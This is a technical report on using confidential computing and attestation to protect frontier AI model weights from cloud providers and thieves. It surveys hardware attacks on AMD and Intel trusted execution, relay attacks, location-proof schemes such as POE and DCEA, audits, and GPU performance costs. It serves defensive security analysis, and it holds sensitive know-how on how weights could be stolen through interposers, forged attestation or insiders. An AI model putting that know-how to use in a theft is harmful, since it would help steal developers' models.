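The microcode-signature flaw of 2025 let a host administrator load microcode that AMD had never approved. Microcode is low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions, and AMD signs each update so that the processor can reject anyone else's. Google found that AMD's signature check used an insecure hash. SEV-SNP evidence gives the microcode's version number but no hash of its contents, so a record from a machine with a vulnerable version can't establish that the microcode was AMD's. Shen and Qin report that AMD fixed CacheWarp,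 StackWarp and the microcode flaw with updates that raise the version numbers in the evidence, so a verifier can require the fixed versions.

HyperTheft comes closest to the developer's main worry because it recovers a neural network's weights. Like TEE.fail, it exploits deterministic encryption, but it does so from the host's software. A host that can see a VM's encrypted memory watches how the ciphertext changes while the network runs. A related attack, CipherSteal, recovers users' inputs in a similar way. AMD's newer processors can hide the ciphertext from the host, which should stop such attacks unless someone taps the memory bus.

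HyperTheft has limited relevance to frontier models. The confidential VM handles the weights while loading them, but the GPU does the multiplications, so the host can observe much less of the calculation. The host could still look for the key and for whatever the software leaves in the VM's memory.

*GPUBreach* (2026) read language-model weights from the memory of a GPU that the attacker shared with the victim, and matched fine-tuned models to the right family with a similarity score above 0.99. The test identified the base model but did not rebuild a working copy. A developer can avoid this attack by never sharing a GPU with another customer.

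All six attacks in this table need control of the host and no special equipment.

| Attack | Hardware | What the attacker gains | Effect on the record | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp (2023) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control over a running VM | No entry for the theft | Yes |
| HyperTheft (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP with visible ciphertext | Weights of a neural network | No entry for the theft | On newer chips that hide ciphertext |
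| Microcode flaw (2025) | AMD SEV-SNP | Unapproved code beneath the VM | Normal entry for a processor nobody can vouch for | Yes |
| StackWarp (2026) | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Control over a running VM, and its keys | No entry for the theft | Yes |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD, shown on Zen 5 | False measurements, or access to memory | Either | Yes |
| Root seed theft (2026) | AMD Milan | Forged reports for any firmware version | False entry that looks normal | No |

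"Fixed" means that a fix exists. The provider still has to install it, and the key service has to refuse machines that lack it. This work is continual because new flaws keep appearing. AMD (2026) published another set in February, including one in a debugging interface with a severity score of 8.7.

### When the provider has the physical access

Intel said TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position, and SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue mitigations. Intel also told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption through a microcode update. Existing servers will therefore stay vulnerable as long as they are in use, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for new hardware that solves the problem.

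Vendors sometimes go beyond what they promise in their threat models and fix an excluded attack when a firmware update is enough. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) describes a physical attack on the Secure Processor. AMD placed this attack outside its threat model too, but still fixed it as an extra layer of defence and gave verifiers a way to check for the fix.

The exclusion is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who fears hackers and other tenants, because the provider keeps both away from the hardware. The Ritual employee says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and that Amazon and Microsoft have comparable protection.

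But here the guards work for the company that the developer wants to check. Chuang and colleagues tell users that they "must ensure they trust their cloud", but a developer that already trusted its cloud would have much less need for attestation. Before 2025, a developer could at least assume that the equipment was too expensive and specialised for anyone to bother. The attack now takes $1,000 and 15 minutes, which is too little to deter a company that could sell or use a frontier model.

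Such a theft would still be hard to keep secret. Somebody has to obtain the device, bring it into the building, fit it to a live machine and collect the results, and any of the people involved might talk. Dionna Glaze, who led much of Google's work on firmware transparency before leaving in 2025, goes further. In remarks that the Ritual employee quotes, she calls it a mistake to try to remove the host from the set of trusted parties. In her view, confidential computing makes it too expensive to force a provider to hand over customers' data, and no provider would order a theft when a single whistleblower could end its multi-billion-dollar business.

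This is a serious argument, but it relies on the provider's incentives, which attestation was meant to make less important. It also applies less well to a few people than to a whole company. TEE.fail requires both physical access and control of the host's operating system. A remote hacker can't touch the machine, and a repair technician may not have an administrator's account, so each would need help. Two employees whose jobs together provide both kinds of access could carry out the attack, and technicians replace memory modules often enough that opening a server wouldn't attract attention.

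The same post raises the possibility that a government could force a provider to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer. Its example is the national security letter, of which the US government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. These letters are demands for records, so they probably could not compel a provider to attack a server. The author also suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys for every chip they sell, but calls this speculative. CENSUS had already noted that Intel can derive the relevant keys for its own chips. With such keys, a government that had power over both the provider and the chip maker might forge evidence without opening a machine.

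In 2024 RAND found that GPUs fell short of SL4's requirement for resistance to physical attack. TEE.fail and Battering RAM show that the main processors do too. With current hardware and up-to-date firmware, a release record can provide good evidence against intruders and most individual employees, but little against a provider willing to open its own servers. In terms of the clean-log formula, such a provider can choose a theft that the developer has no chance of recognising.

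### What revoking a key can repair

Sakurai points out that the manufacturer's certificate ties an attestation key to one chip's identifier, so every quote forged with a stolen key identifies the same chip. A key service that accepts any genuine processor will still accept these quotes. Keysight (2025) calls this "Break Once, Run Everywhere", because one broken processor is enough to defeat every such verifier. If the key service accepts only the 500 chips in the developer's fleet, the thief has to break one of those. This is a major obstacle for an outsider with a second-hand server, but the provider can choose a machine from the fleet and break its chip.

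Revocation can begin only after someone learns of the theft, which a forged quote does not reveal. The developer or provider then has to report the chip to the manufacturer, which adds the chip's certificate to a revocation list, and each verifier has to download the new list. Sakurai warns that this can take time and proposes that organisations keep revocation lists for their own machines. A developer with its own key service can act even sooner by removing the chip from its release policy.

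Suppose staff find signs of tampering inside server 217 on June 10, and it was last inspected on March 1. It has restarted once a day since then, so the log records 101 key releases to it over that period. Deleting the chip from the policy prevents another release but doesn't identify which of the 101 went to the real server, because a forged signature looks the same as a genuine one made with the same key. If the inspection was thorough, the entries up to March 1 can still be trusted. All the later ones are in doubt, and a single false one would have been enough to expose the model's weights.

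The developer can sometimes narrow down which releases were genuine. If other records show that server 217 was answering users' requests from its own GPU on a given day, with output only the real model could produce, the release that morning was probably genuine. This inference fails if the thief ran the stolen weights elsewhere and answered in the server's place. An auditor's copy of an old hash from the log is more useful when the date of the theft is known, because it can then prove that an entry existed before the thief had the key.

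Resetting the processor can make the machine usable again. According to the Ritual employee's post, a factory reset gives an Intel server a new identity and invalidates statements certifying the old one. The developer then has to register the server again and approve its new identity. The reset doesn't show what happened during the previous three months. A provider that still has the interposer can also steal the new key.

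A developer can use the version number in each record to find releases exposed to a firmware flaw. After AMD published the minimum versions for Fabricked, for example, a developer that had kept the evidence could search for every release to a machine with older firmware. The search would list releases that someone could have forged and VMs whose memory someone could have read, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had done either. It is of little use for Milan processors, because a thief with the root seed can put any version number in the report.

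Revocation has no effect on thefts from memory. The attestation was genuine, so there is no false signature to reject, and the thief already has the weights.

### If the signature method itself fails

Every attack so far obtains a private key or misleads the hardware that holds one. None breaks the mathematics of signatures. AMD's attestation reports and Intel's quotes both use ECDSA, a public-key method based on elliptic curves. The signer keeps a secret number $x$ and publishes

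$$X = xG,$$

where $G$ is a fixed point on the curve. Computing $X$ from $x$ is easy, but no publicly known method can recover $x$ from $X$ in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer could do it.

Someone who could recover $x$ would not need an interposer. They could compute any chip's signing key from its certificate and forge evidence for all 500 servers without physical access to them. They could also forge the manufacturer's own certificates. Revoking individual chips would not help, and the manufacturer would have to move its whole product line to a different signature method.

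Old records would also become less trustworthy, because anyone could forge one and backdate it. A record would keep most of its value as evidence if an outside witness had stored its hash before the break. Hash functions don't depend on the same mathematics, so a later forger couldn't easily produce a different record with the same hash.

A developer can prepare for such a break by noting in each release record which algorithm produced each signature, and by regularly giving outsiders the log's hashes. If someone later breaks one of the algorithms, the developer will know which records relied on it and which of those provably predate the break.

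## Whether attestation can show where a machine is

TEE.fail and similar attacks require physical access to the server, so a developer would like to know whether a machine requesting the weights key is in a guarded data centre or in someone's laboratory. Standard evidence identifies the software and the chip but not the location, because the chip produces the same signatures wherever it is. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), a position paper, points out that the evidence doesn't identify the operator either, although the risk of a physical attack depends largely on who the operator is.

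The provider's firmware doesn't show where a machine is. Google publishes the firmware binaries for its confidential VMs. According to the Ritual employee's post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, someone could use one of these binaries to start a VM in a basement and get TDX evidence that looks exactly like evidence from Google's cloud.

### Relayed evidence

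The developer could ask for a second signed statement that the provider issues only to its own machines. If nothing connects this statement to the processor's quote, a thief can get around the check with a relay, in which a machine in one place answers with evidence from a machine elsewhere.

Suppose a thief runs the approved software on a TDX server in a laboratory and also rents a machine from the provider. When the key service sends a nonce, the laboratory server signs a genuine quote that covers the nonce and its VM's public key. The thief forwards the same nonce to the rented machine, which returns the provider's statement. Both signatures are valid and fresh, so the key service encrypts the weights key for the VM in the laboratory, where the thief can attack the hardware. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) calls this a mix-and-match attack. A similar attack pairs a VM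 with a report from a GPU in another building.

"Proof of Cloud" has since become a general term. *Mind the Gap*, a short workshop paper by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, uses it for any cryptographic proof that a confidential workload runs on hardware within a known provider's infrastructure.

### What providers already vouch for

Several weaker signals are available now:

| Signal | What it asserts | Who vouches for it |
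|---|---|---|
| Google's host registry | The chip with this identifier is in Google's fleet | Google, with Intel certifying the identifier |
| Google's virtual TPM certificate | This virtual TPM belongs to a particular VM and project on Google Cloud | Google |
| Azure's virtual TPM certificate | This virtual TPM belongs to a VM on Azure | Microsoft |
| Cloud or region claim in a token | The VM runs in that cloud or region | Whoever signs the token, often the provider |

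None of these involves a chip measuring its location. *TEE engineering Part 1*, a 2024 forum post, describes Azure's attestation token as the provider's signed statement that the protected program is running legitimately in its cloud.

The registry is the newest of the four. The Ritual employee had reported that Google offered no such statement for TDX machines but was working on one. Google's tutorial *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* now describes the check. The verifier takes the Platform Provisioning ID, an identifier unique to the host, from the certificate that comes with the quote and looks it up in a public list. The entry gives a zone and the date when Google last provisioned the machine's attestation certificates. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, has added the lookup to its verification software but would prefer a method that any provider could adopt.

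The tutorial starts its VM in the zone us-central1-c, but the sample entry gives only the region, "us-central1", which contains several zones. A match therefore shows that Google claims the chip as its own and roughly where Google says it is, but doesn't identify a building. The sample entry also has no signature. Google could later change the list, so a developer should save a dated copy with each release record.

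Google also puts a hash of the VM's project number, zone and instance ID into the quote, in a field that the host fills when it creates the VM. A laboratory host could copy those values, so this field is only useful once the registry has confirmed the chip. The tutorial's tool fetches the expected values from a server on Google Cloud. A developer's verifier should take them from the developer's own deployment records instead.

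### Intel's ownership endorsements

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) would let any provider vouch for its machines in a common format. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, a longer post with the same title as the workshop paper, describes the process, which runs roughly like this:

1. The provider records the permanent registration ID of every processor it buys in an inventory.
2. When a server first boots, it generates a Platform Instance Identity (PIID). A manifest signed by Intel links the PIID to the processors inside.
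3. The provider checks those processors against its inventory and signs an endorsement that links the PIID to the owner's name.
4. When a confidential VM on that server requests a quote, the hardware includes the PIID.
5. The verifier confirms that the PIID in the quote matches the one in the endorsement, and that it trusts whoever signed the endorsement.

This would stop a thief who extracts an attestation key from a second-hand server, because the forged quotes would contain that server's PIID, which no provider would have endorsed.

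However, POE identifies a machine's owner, not its location. In *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (2026), Intel engineers Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney propose a format in which an endorsement can assert only the owner's name, preferably as an internet domain. They suggest that a provider could use separate signing certificates for separate fleets. A provider could also use a separate certificate for each site, which would show where the provider claims the machine is.

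The proposal also has no way to revoke a single endorsement. Revoking a signing certificate invalidates every endorsement under it, and a factory reset ends an endorsement by changing the PIID. Otherwise, an endorsement lasts until it expires. Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods, but their example runs from June 2, 2026 to June 2, 2031, and Intel's tool defaults to five years.

### Two roots of trust in one machine

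Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to defeat the mix-and-match attack. Intel vouches for the processor, and the provider vouches for a TPM in its data centre by certifying the TPM's permanent key. The verifier then needs proof that the processor and the TPM are in the same machine.

Part of that proof comes from overlapping measurements. As a confidential VM starts, its virtual TPM and the TDX hardware both record the boot. The virtual TPM's registers 2 to 5, for example, cover the kernel, the RAM disk and the boot settings, as RTMR1 does on the TDX side. If the two records disagree, they describe different VMs. But matching records can still come from different VMs, because machines with identical software have identical measurements, as Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge.

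They therefore add a sealed key, which works best on a bare-metal server, a whole physical machine that the customer rents and sets up:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the host software, including the hypervisor and the virtual TPM program, into registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold the approved values.
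3. The physical TPM signs a hash of the new public key, which connects it to the provider's certificate.
4. The confidential VM puts a hash of the same public key into its TDX quote.
5. The verifier checks both sets of signatures, the nonces, the hash and the measurements.

In a key release, the quote must also cover the nonce $n$ and the VM's own public key $pk$. If $A$ is the virtual TPM's public key, the VM could combine all three:

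$$\mathrm{REPORTDATA} = H(n \,\|\, pk \,\|\, A)$$

The hash defeats a relay only if the measured software on the cloud machine won't sign for a VM somewhere else. A VM in a laboratory reaches its TPM through the host, so a dishonest host could give it the key of a TPM in the cloud, and the VM would hash that key. Rezabek and colleagues prove formally that accepted evidence comes from one machine, but they assume that the attacker can't tamper with the hardware and that the provider issues honest certificates.

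DCEA also has a version for ordinary confidential VMs, where the provider runs the host and the virtual TPM. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that this version relies on the provider's operational integrity. A dishonest provider could have its virtual TPM sign for a VM in another building.

### How long the checks take

Rezabek and colleagues timed each component separately, with 500 runs of each. Getting a quote took about 0.3 seconds from a virtual TPM and 0.55 seconds from a physical one. TDX attestation took about 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud but 1.1 seconds on their own server. Comparing the measurements took another 0.2 seconds. They put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds. Even the slower figures add up to less than two seconds, which is negligible for a server that loads its weights once a day.

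Time limits on attestation responses might catch a badly built relay, but they don't look precise enough to establish which building a machine is in. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach say that time limits on simultaneous challenges make long relay paths observable. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a relay to a laboratory 1,000 km away adds about 10 milliseconds to the round trip, and one across a city would add less than a millisecond. These delays are small next to the 300 to 550 milliseconds the TPM needs to produce its quote, and that time varies noticeably between requests on physical TPMs.

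### A moved machine and a false inventory

POE and DCEA both work against an outsider who has no machine on the provider's list. They do much less against the provider that keeps the list:

| Situation | Google's registry | POE | DCEA on bare metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's server in a laboratory | Fails | Fails | Fails, if the defence against relays works |
| A listed machine that the provider moves to a laboratory | Passes until Google updates the list | Passes until the endorsement expires or the provider withdraws it | Passes, because the TPM moves too |
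| A laboratory machine that the provider adds to its list | Passes | Passes | Passes, if the provider certifies the TPM |
| A machine in the data centre with a modified hypervisor | Passes | Passes | Fails, because the sealed key won't work |

Flashbots describes moved servers as a known weakness. If someone steals a server, or a dishonest operator hands one over, it keeps its PIID as long as it restarts without a factory reset, so its attestation still shows that it belongs to the cloud. Intel's signed manifest doesn't prevent this, since it shows only which processors are in the server.

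The release log might offer some evidence that a server has been moved, because moving it means switching it off, and the VM then has to request the key again. In the hypothetical fleet of 500, a server that missed its ten-minute restart window would stand out. The provider could still blame a crash, or move the server while it was supposedly under repair.

DCEA's advantage over POE, shown in the last row, is that it provides evidence of what host software is running on a machine. POE shows who owns the machine, but it wouldn't reveal that a rogue employee had installed a modified hypervisor. Rezabek and colleagues recommend using both methods together.

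### The provider as custodian or suspect

Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as "a disinterested, mutually trusted third party". Like Dionna Glaze, they argue that a provider has too much to lose by attacking its own servers. This makes sense for the cases they have in mind. If a small company offers an AI service and says it runs on Google Cloud, its customers may worry that the company runs it on a server in its own office. Google has no stake in the matter and can confirm that the machine is in its fleet.

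A frontier developer may instead worry about its provider, which already has the machine in its own building and so doesn't need to relay evidence or move anything. The provider's staff could fit an interposer to a listed server where it stands. Better location evidence does not address this attack, because every statement about the server's location would already be true.

Such evidence still helps against other thieves, like the one with a stolen administrator account and a laboratory machine. A list of approved chips would also keep that machine out, but the provider usually supplies the information in the list, and a signed endorsement makes the provider accountable for that information. If an endorsed server later turns up in a laboratory, the developer has a signed claim from the provider that was no longer true, and the provider has to explain how the machine left its building.

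The record needs to include the original certificates and quotes so that an investigator can recheck where the machine was. A virtual TPM's certificates often include the region and zone, so Rezabek and colleagues suggest that the VM could compare the evidence itself and reveal only a yes or no. That would protect the operator's privacy, but the investigator would have no evidence to recheck.

### Inspections, seals and outside audits

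Someone other than the provider could confirm where the machines are. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of blockchain projects, has human witnesses verify that particular processors are under a particular provider's control. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes a session with prepared scripts, random challenges, live checks of TDX quotes, and files saved for audit. It had apparently covered five machines, with a sixth to follow. According to the Ritual employee, human witnessing is the only level of the alliance's scheme in operation, and checking each processor in person doesn't scale. Two further levels, one based on DCEA and one with continuous monitoring, are only planned.

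An inspector has to guard against relays too, because the server in the rack could forward the inspector's nonce to a server elsewhere. The simplest precaution is to disconnect the server in the rack from the network, send it a nonce from a laptop, and record the chip identifier in the signed reply. The inspector can then compare that identifier with the provider's inventory.

This confirms the location on the day of the visit. To learn whether anyone opens the server afterwards, the inspector could put numbered tamper-evident seals on the case. Rezabek and colleagues mention tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion-detection records as ways to extend their method to machines outside the cloud. These measures would be at least as useful in the cloud for a developer that distrusts its provider, since they address the interposer directly.

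Checking only a sample of the servers is a weak safeguard, because all of them hold the same weights and a thief needs to open just one. Suppose that an inspector checks 50 of the 500 servers at random each month. The chance of finding one broken seal is 10% in the first month. If the seal stays broken, the chance of finding it within a year is

$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 72\%.$$

By then the thief may have had the weights for months. Checking every server monthly would ensure the inspector finds any broken seal within a month, and would limit how many release records are in doubt. But technicians replace memory modules regularly, and each repair would need a witness and a new seal. Keeping the developer's servers in a separate room, as RAND recommends for other reasons, would also help.

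An outside auditor could also sign the endorsements, since Bronk and colleagues allow the signer to be someone other than the owner. A developer could then accept only endorsements from an auditor it trusts. If the auditor inspected each machine every 90 days and issued endorsements that expired after the same period, a moved machine could keep passing for at most 90 days instead of five years. The provider would have to agree by contract to give the auditor enough access to find a hidden interposer as well as a missing server.

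### What is available on GPU machines

As of 2026, these methods work on few of the machines that run large models. Google demonstrates its registry lookup on a TDX machine without a GPU. The lookup should also work on the a3-highgpu-1g, which combines TDX with an H100, because its quotes come with the same kind of certificate. It won't work on the g4-standard-48, a newer confidential GPU machine that Google Cloud's *release notes* list as generally available from August 7, 2026. That machine uses plain AMD SEV, so it produces no TDX quote to take the identifier from, and the developer has to rely on Google's virtual TPM.

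On Azure's H100 machines, which use AMD SEV-SNP, the location evidence comes from Microsoft's virtual TPM certificate and attestation tokens. The Ritual employee knew of no AMD equivalent to POE. DCEA doesn't work on these machines either, because SEV-SNP has no registers for measurements after launch and the measurements from Microsoft's firmware layer don't overlap in the way the method requires.

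POE wasn't ready for general use. Benny_Intel wrote in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, that the first release of Intel's tool could only extract the identifiers. Bronk and colleagues describe signed endorsements that the tool generates, so Intel has evidently developed it further, but the endorsement format was still a draft in July 2026. For DCEA, Rezabek and colleagues found that only Google offered TDX both as a managed service and on bare metal with access to a physical TPM.

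A very large customer may be able to negotiate for more. Google Cloud says it hosts part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute on machines with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. It also says the two companies developed an open-source host stack for it. This setup has the main elements of DCEA, which are a second root of trust from the provider and host software that outsiders can inspect.

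Even on machines where these checks work, they locate the processor but not the GPU, so the developer still depends on the measured software in the VM to link the two.

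## Which frontier deployments the method can cover

Azure and Google Cloud both list confidential GPU machines, but each machine has only one GPU, which is too few for a frontier model. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) needs more than a dozen. NVIDIA's newer modes can protect eight GPUs in one confidential VM with little loss of speed, and eight GPUs are enough for some very large models. To use these modes, a developer has to find a partner that offers them or run its own servers.

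### One GPU per machine

Azure's NCC H100 v5 family of virtual machines comes in a single size, with one H100 NVL GPU. According to Microsoft, that GPU has 94 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on the usual H100. In March 2026, the NCC H100 v5 family was the only one on Microsoft's list of confidential GPU machines. In *Now in General Availability*, NVIDIA's announcement of the machines, Su recommends them for small and medium-sized models such as Llama 2 and the speech recogniser Whisper.

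Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* listed two confidential machines with GPUs in September 2026, again with one GPU each. The a3-highgpu-1g has an H100 and Intel TDX. The g4-standard-48 has an RTX PRO 6000 and plain AMD SEV, so Google controls the firmware that takes its measurements. Google offers the G4 in 36 zones and the A3 in three, so the G4 is much easier to get, although its evidence is weaker.

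Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* also limits the A3 to Spot VMs, cheaper capacity that customers can't reserve and Google can take back at short notice. Whenever Google reclaims a machine, the replacement VM has to attest and request the weights key without advance planning, and a thief's request is harder to notice among many unplanned ones.

Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, so take one trillion parameters as an example. At one byte per parameter, the weights need

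$$10^{12} \times 1\ \text{byte} = 1{,}000\ \text{GB}, \qquad \frac{1{,}000\ \text{GB}}{80\ \text{GB}} = 12.5.$$

That means 13 ordinary H100s, or 11 of Azure's larger ones, before counting the memory needed for conversations in progress. Storing each parameter in half a byte, which works well for some models, still takes seven H100s.

A developer can't simply join 13 of these machines. Google Cloud doesn't support clusters of its confidential GPU machines, and Azure's machine has a network limit of 40 gigabits (5 GB) per second. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a measured 156 GB per second for a common type of exchange among four B200 GPUs in one server, with encryption on. GPUs that share a large model exchange data constantly, so a network about 30 times slower would leave them waiting most of the time.

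The whole chain from attestation to release record can work today for smaller models that fit on one GPU. An 80 GB H100 can hold a model of up to roughly 70 billion parameters at one byte each, with some memory to spare, and many developers sell models of that size alongside their largest ones.

The public lists also understate what a large customer can get. Google's servers for Apple's Private Cloud Compute combine TDX with Blackwell GPUs, and no machine on Google's public list does.

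### Eight GPUs in one confidential VM

Large models usually run on servers with eight GPUs. Each GPU holds part of the weights, and the GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink for every piece of text they process. NVIDIA protects these exchanges on its newer GPUs but not on the H100 and H200.

On those older GPUs, the eight-GPU mode is called Protected PCIe. One confidential VM gets all eight GPUs and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them, and NVIDIA supports no other arrangement (NVIDIA, 2025). The VM still encrypts what it sends to the GPUs over PCIe, but the GPUs send data to each other over NVLink in plaintext, because NVIDIA removed that encryption to improve performance.

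The switches belong to the VM, so the host's software shouldn't be able to read the traffic, and a thief would have to tap the links inside the server. The traffic normally consists of intermediate results, which would expose users' conversations and might reveal something about the weights. Reconstructing a model from these results would be far harder than copying the weights directly.

The exception is a loading program that sends each block of weights to one GPU, which passes it on to the others. The weights themselves then cross NVLink in plaintext. A developer can avoid this by approving only software that loads each GPU separately over PCIe.

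A switch with altered firmware could copy everything that passes through it, so the key service needs evidence about the switches too. NVIDIA's attestation for this mode covers both the GPUs and the switches. A complete release record would contain the processor's evidence, eight GPU reports and evidence from four switches.

Protected PCIe has two other drawbacks for a developer:

- It can't change its encryption keys while the VM is running. NVIDIA warns that an attacker with access to the machine could collect encrypted traffic and try to break it, and advises users to restart the VM when they want new keys. Each restart means another release of the weights key.
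- NVIDIA's list of supported processors includes AMD's Milan generation, which a key service should refuse because Shen and Qin extracted its root secret.

Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic as well. In August 2025 NVIDIA allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM, a limit it described as temporary. By 2026 it supported up to eight on its HGX B200 and B300 servers, and Asad and Grunseid ran models on eight B200s in one confidential VM.

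The table compares the modes. The memory figures come from NVIDIA for the H200 and from Asad and Grunseid for the B200.

| Mode | GPUs per VM | Total memory | Room for 1,000 GB of weights? | Link to the processor | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single H100 | 1 | 80 GB | No | Encrypted | None |
| Protected PCIe, H100 | 8 | 640 GB | No | Encrypted | Plaintext |
| Protected PCIe, H200 | 8 | 1,128 GB | Yes, with 128 GB left | Encrypted | Plaintext |
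| Blackwell, B200 | Up to 8 | 1,464 GB | Yes, with 464 GB left | Encrypted | Encrypted |

In every mode, it is safest to assume that the weights are in plaintext in GPU memory. The 128 GB left on the H200 server would limit how many users it could serve at once, so the B200 server is the more practical choice for a model this large.

NVIDIA lists Hyper-V, the Microsoft hypervisor behind Azure, as supporting Protected PCIe, so the obstacle on Azure may be commercial rather than technical. However, neither cloud's public list includes an eight-GPU confidential machine.

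### Between servers and across racks

A model too large for one server has to be split across several, and NVIDIA's confidential modes don't protect the network between them.

GPUs in different servers normally exchange data through GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory without involving the processor. NVIDIA lists this as incompatible with confidential computing, so the data has to go through the VM instead. The GPU encrypts the data and sends it to the VM, which decrypts it. Software in the VM must then encrypt it again before handing it to the host's network card. The receiving server does the same in reverse. If the developer's software leaves out the network encryption, the host can read the traffic.

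Asad and Grunseid describe this detour but didn't measure its overhead. The detour also affects models that fit on one server, because operators often use some servers to process users' prompts and others to generate the answers, which requires moving large amounts of data quickly between the two groups. TDISP could remove the detour if both the GPU and the network card supported it, but the hardware and driver support wasn't shipping for the machine Asad and Grunseid tested.

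When a model is split across servers, each server needs its own confidential VM, attestation and key release, and the VMs have to check each other's attestation before they exchange anything. The developer could encrypt each server's part of the weights under a different key, so that a thief who obtained one key would get only part of the model.

NVIDIA's largest systems avoid much of the network problem by connecting a whole rack of GPUs with NVLink. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, reports that 72-GPU Vera Rubin NVL72 racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Azure and Oracle by July 2026. Customers may not be able to rent these racks in confidential mode, though, so a developer would have to check with each provider.

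Google Cloud offers the system as bare-metal instances, which keeps Google's hypervisor off the machine, but Google's staff still have physical access to it. To get a release record from such a rack, a developer needs signed evidence from the rack's processors, GPUs and switches, as it does with a smaller server.

### What the protection costs

NVIDIA measured the performance overhead of confidential computing on an HGX B300, a Blackwell Ultra server, running the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5. It compared the same virtual machine with confidential computing off and on, at seven load levels and two prompt lengths.

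The server produced 1.0% to 7.5% less text per second with confidential mode on. The loss was largest with 128 simultaneous requests and short prompts, and smallest with 32 requests and long prompts. NVIDIA's claim of up to 98% of normal performance is accurate, but only two of the 14 results reached that level, and the average loss was 3.9%.

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran a broader test. Their company is separate from NVIDIA, but its name suggests that it also has an interest in the technology. They used one server with Intel processors and eight B200s, and ran each workload with confidential mode on and off, using the same disks and GPUs. They restarted the machine between runs because leftover programs distorted the results. One early run showed a 16% loss on a workload that really lost 2%.

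| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Running the same model on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| Running a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU, with modified software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Running an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, with standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, with 16-bit numbers or a tuned model | 11% to 13% |
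| Training on eight GPUs, with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The first two rows are the most reliable, because Asad and Grunseid repeated those runs five times in each mode. Many of their other figures come from single runs and could be off by about two percentage points.

The standard software normally copies each new piece of text from the GPU to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the copy blocks everything else, so the GPU has to wait. Moving the copy to a separate worker removes almost all of the slowdown.

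The GPU also takes longer to accept each command, by about 12 microseconds. For software that sends $n$ commands for each step of text generation, the added time is roughly

$$t \approx n \times 12\ \mu\text{s}.$$

One popular program sent about 185 commands per step, for a predicted delay of 2.2 milliseconds and a measured delay of 2.28. Software that bundles many commands into one avoids most of this delay.

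With several GPUs, the remaining overhead comes from encrypting NVLink traffic and falls mostly on processing the prompt. On the 229-billion-parameter model, the performance loss was 14.4% with 256-token answers but only 1.1% with 2,048-token answers. A service that gives long answers therefore loses less performance than one that classifies documents or gives one-line replies.

Loading the weights is also slower, though not by enough to matter much. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to a GPU in confidential mode at about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 GB in another, compared with 51.6 GB without it. If a trillion-parameter model is split across eight GPUs, each receives 125 GB. Loading takes 13 to 36 seconds if all eight load in parallel and the disks can keep up. They didn't measure how long attestation and starting the VM take.

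For the hypothetical fleet of 500 servers, serving the same number of users would require buying 16 more servers with a 3% loss, or 270 more with a 35% loss. The cost of confidential inference therefore depends largely on whether someone has adapted the software. With adapted software, the cost is low enough to be a weak reason for not using it.

### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

Frontier models also run on chips that cloud providers design. According to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026), Google trains and serves Gemini on its TPUs and sells TPU access to nearly 100 customers, including frontier labs. Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and NVIDIA's GPUs. If a developer uses the method only on its NVIDIA servers, the copies of the weights on other chips are not covered.

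Until recently, Google Cloud customers couldn't use a TPU in a confidential VM. Google's TPU 8tx, announced on November 9, 2026, is meant to change this. It connects Google's TPU 8t chips to AMD EPYC processors, and AMD calls it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*, 2026).

According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, AMD's processor protects the VM's memory and checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to that memory. Weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, and hardware isolates them while the TPU is using them. Each TPU has 216 GB of memory, so a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would need at least five TPUs.

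Important security details were still unpublished in mid-November, according to TechRadar. A developer would want to know these before releasing a key:

- Does a remote verifier receive a signed report from the TPU, or only the processor's word that it checked the TPU?
- Does the machine use SEV-SNP or plain SEV? AMD's description refers only to SEV.
- Who certifies the TPU's identity? Google designs the chip, so Google is the likely answer.

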